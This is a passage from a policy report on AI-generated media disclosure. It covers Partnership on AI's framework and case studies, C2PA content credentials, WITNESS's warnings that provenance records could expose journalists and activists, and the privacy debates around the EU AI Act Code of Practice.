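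A label would have helped viewers who thought the party had burned a real flag, but it would have done little for people who objected to any image of the flag burning. PAI cites no evidence of how many people were in each group. It concedes that Code for Africa's recommendations would not have prevented anyone from making or spreading the video.

### PAI's conclusions and the unchanged framework

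Companies that had tried labels on a large scale supplied stronger evidence of the limits of labelling. Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and found that it also appeared on pictures with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In its case study, Google said that labelling some pictures might lead people to assume the rest were authentic. It also warned that a simple notice of whether AI was involved could make people worse at judging what to trust.

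The Stanford researchers examined child sexual abuse material made with AI, which causes harm as soon as someone creates it, even earlier than the sexual deepfakes in Mozilla's example. They still wanted builders to include marks because these can help police and moderators.

PAI's recommendations changed as the cases came in. In March 2024, it wanted builders to add indirect disclosure and creators to label even artistic uses of AI. It also wanted more public education so that people would understand the labels. By November, it was also calling for a better definition of which uses of AI matter enough to disclose, and for descriptive context about content whether or not AI was involved.

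*Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), which PAI published in June 2025, gives the most developed version of PAI's position. It recommends provenance information for all kinds of content, including authentic recordings, with prominent labels for high-risk material and subtler signs for the rest. It also calls for the industry to agree on which edits are significant and urges policymakers to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections. PAI had always presented voluntary commitments as a complement to regulation, so its position is closer to Mozilla's view that voluntary rules are not enough than the framework's voluntary status suggests.

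PAI has not updated the framework to reflect these conclusions. In March 2024 it listed changes that would inform later versions, including advice to use more than one disclosure method and a clearer threshold for content "synthetic enough" to need a label. A year later it promised to incorporate the lessons of the cases "in the coming months". In August 2026 the version on its website still had the 2023 wording, although PAI had planned to review the text every year. The case studies were also meant to be yearly, but the website lists only one from each supporter.

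### What the cases leave out

First-round participants wrote their cases under common headings, which PAI later changed for Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the original form, PAI asked participants which obstacles they "overcame" in using the framework and what opportunities it had created. PAI did not ask how many files they had marked, how many marks survived sharing, or whether viewers understood the marks. Participants could also write about either a broad policy or a single difficult decision, which makes the results hard to compare.

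The case studies can reveal reasons that companies rarely publish, such as why OpenAI retreated from text detection. They cannot show how often a company follows the framework, or whether the framework changed its behaviour. OpenAI, for example, also gave the White House commitments and a wish to keep up with its competitors as reasons. Partnership on AI pressed the writers for more detail and acknowledged that technology companies often promote voluntary schemes to keep regulation away. Leibowicz and Cardona describe the cases as a "limited sample".

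In a survey published in the same month as the final cases, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig compared the practices of 50 widely used AI image generators with the AI Act's upcoming requirements. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 of the systems (38%) and visible deepfake labelling in 9 (18%). The survey came more than a year before Article 50 applied, so it doesn't show whether generators comply now. But it included products whose makers had made no commitments to PAI, and it suggests that most popular generators still lacked adequate marks two years after the framework appeared. The true share with machine-readable marking may have been somewhat higher, because outsiders can miss a watermark when only the company that made it has the detector.

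## WITNESS on privacy, surveillance and the EU rules

WITNESS told PAI that a voluntary framework could not replace enforceable rules, and from late 2025 it took part in the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice. Unlike EFF, it wants AI companies to record more about how content was made. But it works with people who film human rights abuses, and a detailed record could help the abusers find them.

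### From ProofMode to C2PA

From 2012, WITNESS worked with the Guardian Project, which develops privacy and security apps, on ProofMode, a tool for making recordings that others can verify. In 2019 it published *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, by Ivens and Gregory, whose title refers to the check marks that provenance systems might put on verified footage. *Ticks* argued that these systems had to protect privacy and set out what their designers should consider. The following year, WITNESS contributed human rights examples to a white paper from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group whose work helped lead to C2PA. WITNESS joined C2PA as soon as it formed in 2021.

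*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, by two WITNESS staff members (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), describes what the organization achieved at C2PA. WITNESS helped write guiding principles that commit C2PA to protecting privacy and checking its specifications for possible abuse. When a proposed feature threatened human rights, WITNESS could cite these principles instead of arguing from scratch. It also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. It led an assessment that lists 38 potential harms, consulting people in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

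An earlier breakdown in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* listed five harms under loss of privacy and six under loss of liberty, discrimination and lack of due diligence. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warned that someone could combine C2PA data with other sources to target individuals and groups. C2PA had published a version of the surveillance warning well before WITNESS devoted a report to it.

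Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory acknowledge that WITNESS had not secured mandatory safeguards by June 2025. C2PA's guidance recommends, for example, that software give creators effective control over their personal information, but companies don't have to follow it. They could even cite its existence as evidence that they had dealt with the problem. It was also too early to tell whether the recommended safeguards would prevail over commercial pressure.

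WITNESS wanted an independent body to examine products that comply with the standard but still harm people. The body was still only a concept, but it would be able to recommend penalties, including withdrawing a product's signing certificate. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory name no technical feature that C2PA dropped or changed because of WITNESS, so WITNESS's influence is easier to see in C2PA's principles and committees than in the technology.

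### How a record can expose someone

WITNESS launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Jacobo Castellanos was the lead author, and around thirty experts reviewed the report. At the launch he still called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. Mike Masnick quotes the report at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, published that August. The quoted passages describe four ways credentials could expose people.

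A law or platform could require people to attach their identity to their work before publishing it. For example, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. The government would not need to change the C2PA standard, which permits compulsory identity fields because they have legitimate uses. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is that a well-meaning regulator will require C2PA credentials without understanding what they can reveal.

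A credential can contain a name, a caption or a device identifier, and the software may not explain who can read it. A photographer who adds her name to claim credit for a picture may not realise that it will stay with the file. A software company can cause this without bad intent by putting convenience ahead of privacy in its design.

Someone could collect months of an activist's photographs and use their times, places and device identifiers to map her movements, even if no single file gave her away. In one of the report's scenarios, a human rights organisation keeps its name off footage from a conflict zone but openly signs its work elsewhere, and both sets of files carry the signature of the same editing tool. If thousands of people use this tool worldwide but only four organisations used it in that region that month, a hostile government would have only four to consider, and might already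 know which of them had staff there.

Signing a file can involve contacting outside servers to get a timestamp, confirm that a certificate is still valid, or store the manifest. These requests, and similar ones made when someone checks a file, can leave a record of the device, place and time. If the flooded station picture were a real photograph that embarrassed a government, a server log could reveal who in the messaging group had tried to verify it. WITNESS objects that the C2PA specifications require neither consent to these requests nor notice of them. The danger depends on the tool, because software that does the whole check on the viewer's own device need not contact a server.

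### The filmmaker's clip

The report applies these risks to seven hypothetical scenarios of what could happen under the standard. They are not evidence that it has happened or of how often it might. *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, describes one in which someone loses the chance to verify online content because the government dislikes their ideology. The scenario Masnick quotes most fully is about a documentary filmmaker.

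She edits with software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. During installation, she entered her name, email address and country when prompted. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, using an identity extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) that is separate from the core C2PA standard. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened and is worded for people who know the C2PA specifications.

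For most of the year this does her no harm, because she wants credit for her documentary. Near the end of production, she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but she exports it in the usual way, which attaches her name to it.

Nobody in this story uses AI or sets out to identify her. The organisation could remove her name before publishing the clip if it thought to look, but anyone who obtained the original file could still read her name. Posting the clip on a social network that deletes metadata might have protected her by accident. C2PA's efforts to make credentials more durable weaken that protection. If the software had stored a copy of the manifest online and put a watermark in the video, someone could use the watermark to find her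 details again.

Real software has some of the same features as the scenario. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video* describes a demonstration of Adobe Premiere, a video editor that lets users add their identity to a file. Users choose whether to do this, whereas in the scenario it is a hidden default. But Premiere also includes the credentials of all the source files in the exported video, so leaving out their name would not necessarily remove personal details a camera had already recorded.

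### Is identity really optional?

C2PA can reasonably reply that the fault in the filmmaker's story lies with a software company that chose a bad default. C2PA (2025) describes adoption of its standard as "opt-in" and says that the specifications should meet privacy requirements and take account of human rights. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, writes in *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) that C2PA itself now covers only the hardware and software behind a file. The creator's identity belongs in the CAWG extension. C2PA also allows redaction, which removes particular statements from a manifest.

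The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, tested this kind of assurance in its September 2025 technical review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. It found that the standard provides for opt-in and redaction, but products built on it can override both. The filmmaker sees C2PA as a labelling system and doesn't realise how much identifiable information it may contain. Kate Kaye, who co-wrote the review, told Fortune in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) that many people share this misunderstanding.

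Removing a name also leaves the signature in place. C2PA accepts only signatures backed by X.509 certificates, the type that websites use for secure connections. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the authority that issued such a certificate can always recognise it. If a photographer signs two pictures with the same certificate, anyone can tell that the same person signed both, even if neither includes a name. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for every picture, so viewers cannot link two pictures through their certificates, but the issuer can still trace each one.

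Paquin has built prototypes of two stronger protections. With a selective credential, a photographer could prove that she belonged to a news agency without revealing which member she was. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the identifying parts of an ordinary certificate with mathematical evidence that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted issuer. Either would prevent viewers and the issuer from identifying her. However, selective credentials would require a change to the C2PA standard, and existing checking software can't read files anonymised with the zero-knowledge method.

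C2PA is right that nobody has to include a name, but a file without one may still be traceable. The risk is greatest when the file is signed by a person's own camera or phone, or with their own certificate. If an AI company signs a generated picture with its own certificate, the signature identifies the company and not the customer.

Defenders of the EU rules can also point out that Article 50 requires marks on AI output but does not require identifying who used the AI. This is a good answer to Masnick's headline about AI watermark mandates. The filmmaker's clip is genuine, so Article 50 would not require a mark on it, and her distributors were the ones who made her use the software. Masnick's wider concern is that the law is turning a voluntary technical standard into infrastructure that everyone has to use. AI Frontiers notes that neither the EU nor California requires C2PA by name, but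 that it is the leading way to comply.

The EU Code's details are also less alarming than the scenarios. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the second draft, signed metadata had to include whether AI had made or altered the content, an identifier that other marks could refer to, and how to reach the provider's detector. The draft did not require the user's name. Still, a company that recorded which account produced each identifier could trace a file to a customer. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026) warned in February that persistent identifiers could be used to identify and profile people.

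### What WITNESS asked of the Code

WITNESS supported the first draft's requirement for several kinds of mark on the same content. When some stakeholders doubted that this was feasible, WITNESS replied that Adobe, Google and OpenAI products already did it. Its main complaint was that the draft did not address privacy. In its January comments, WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters to keep personally identifiable information out of marks by default, to limit and protect any user data that was strictly necessary, and to avoid exposing that data or centralising control over it.

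The second draft had privacy language for watermarks, fingerprinting and logging, but not for signed metadata, which WITNESS regarded as the main way to comply. In its response of 30 March, WITNESS argued that the EU's general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. Countries with weaker privacy laws might also copy the Code.

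WITNESS also objected that, under the instruction to preserve existing metadata, a company that deleted someone's name to protect them would technically break the Code. It proposed an exception for personal information if the person asked for its removal or it wasn't necessary to the record. The company would still have to keep everything else in the record.

When the rules took effect in August, WITNESS (2026) called the final Code "real progress". It welcomed the layered marks and the free detectors that had to respect privacy. Two of its staff, Santos and Castellanos (2026), also praised the binding rules on making labels accessible to disabled people in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*. But WITNESS had lost the argument that mattered most to it. The Code requires a mark showing that AI generated or manipulated the content, but only encourages companies to record what the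 AI did.

WITNESS wants each file to carry a "recipe", its term for a history of the human and AI contributions. Suppose a photographer takes a real picture of a flooded station and uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by. If the edit is substantial enough to require a mark, the picture may get much the same warning as one generated entirely by AI. A recipe would show that a camera took the picture and that AI removed one person. It would also deal with the problem Young and colleagues identified, that someone can use a trivial AI edit to discredit a real photograph.

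WITNESS also wanted visible labels to lead to this history. It suggested that the Code either adopt a single neutral icon that people could open for more information or define shared categories such as "AI-generated" and "AI-manipulated". The second draft called for labels by category but dropped the definitions, and WITNESS warned that platforms would label the same content differently.

The first draft included a measure for building marks into open-weight models during training. The second draft omitted it, and WITNESS urged the drafters not to give in to objections from open-source developers. It argued that people using these models privately would otherwise have no duty to mark anything, and that some of them would be spreading disinformation. WITNESS said the original developer should mark the model, anyone who adapted it should preserve the mark where feasible, and hosting sites should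 check for the mark and add one if it was missing.

WITNESS conceded that extensive retraining, or merging a model with another, could defeat current marking methods, but argued that "imperfect friction is still friction". This argument is persuasive for casual users, who rarely retrain models, but weaker for the determined propagandists WITNESS mentions, because they have the most reason to remove the mark or use an older model without one. The final Code encourages marking for open-weight models but does not require it.

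WITNESS disagrees with EFF and with Young and colleagues about who should have access to detectors. In its January comments, it accepted that open access creates security problems but said these did not justify restricting access. It preferred decentralised checking that works wherever people encounter the content, because a central website would make them leave the app they were using. Checks on the user's device would also avoid some of the server logs that WITNESS later warned about.

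Santos and Castellanos also object to the exemption for personal use, which covers many of the privately made deepfakes that go viral. Ending it would be hard to reconcile with WITNESS's concern for anonymity, because the authorities can hardly enforce a labelling duty against private individuals without identifying them. Like Mozilla, Santos and Castellanos accept that labels do little for victims of sexual deepfakes, and they look to other EU laws to get such images removed.

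### How content was made, and by whom

WITNESS can ask for both more provenance data and less surveillance because it divides the data into two kinds. It wants to make system provenance compulsory, meaning information about the tools and models used, what they did and in what order. Personal or contextual provenance is information that leads back to individuals, original files or identifying circumstances. WITNESS wants the Code to keep this information out of the record unless the appropriate person chooses to include it. WITNESS's *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* had summarised the idea in 2025 as recording the "how" of AI use and not the "who".

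WITNESS believed that the Code's drafters had made the whole history optional partly to protect privacy. Under its distinction, they could have addressed that concern by requiring only the technical part. Mozilla also wanted limits on records that could expose creators, but WITNESS gave the drafters wording they could have adopted.

The distinction would protect the filmmaker, whose name is clearly personal. It works less well in WITNESS's conflict-zone scenario, where an editing tool's signature identifies the organisation. Information about tools is system provenance, so the compulsory part of the record could include the signature that exposed the staff. Article 50 would not apply to footage the staff had only filmed, but it might apply if they used AI to replace witnesses' faces. A record could name a general type of tool instead of a particular product, but it would then be less useful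 to anyone investigating a fake.

### Footage without a record

People who leave out credentials to stay safe risk being disbelieved instead. WITNESS already sees people dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and its *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) describes such denial as a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS warned that uneven marking would create a "systematic bias" in favour of labelled content. The World Privacy Forum likewise found that missing metadata could lower trust in a file.

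Adding credentials may not be enough either, because the tools that check them rely on lists of trusted signers. Fortune reported that the World Privacy Forum feared these lists would sideline marginalised voices. In January, WITNESS described C2PA's certification programme as "gated" and said it may be less accessible to a range of deployers than to the providers of AI systems.

WITNESS therefore insists that authentic material should not lose credibility just because it has no label or provenance record, and it defends a "right to remain unverified". Such a right could stop governments and platforms from demanding credentials, but viewers could still draw their own conclusions. As in the earlier example of 1,000 news pictures, a missing record becomes real evidence of fakery once most genuine photographs have one. The filmmaker could strip the credentials from her clip, but that would make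 it easier for the company to call the footage fake. Paquin's prototypes suggest a better option, in which the clip carries proof that a trusted signer signed it without revealing which one. The filmmaker could use this only if the press freedom organisation had software that could read the proof.
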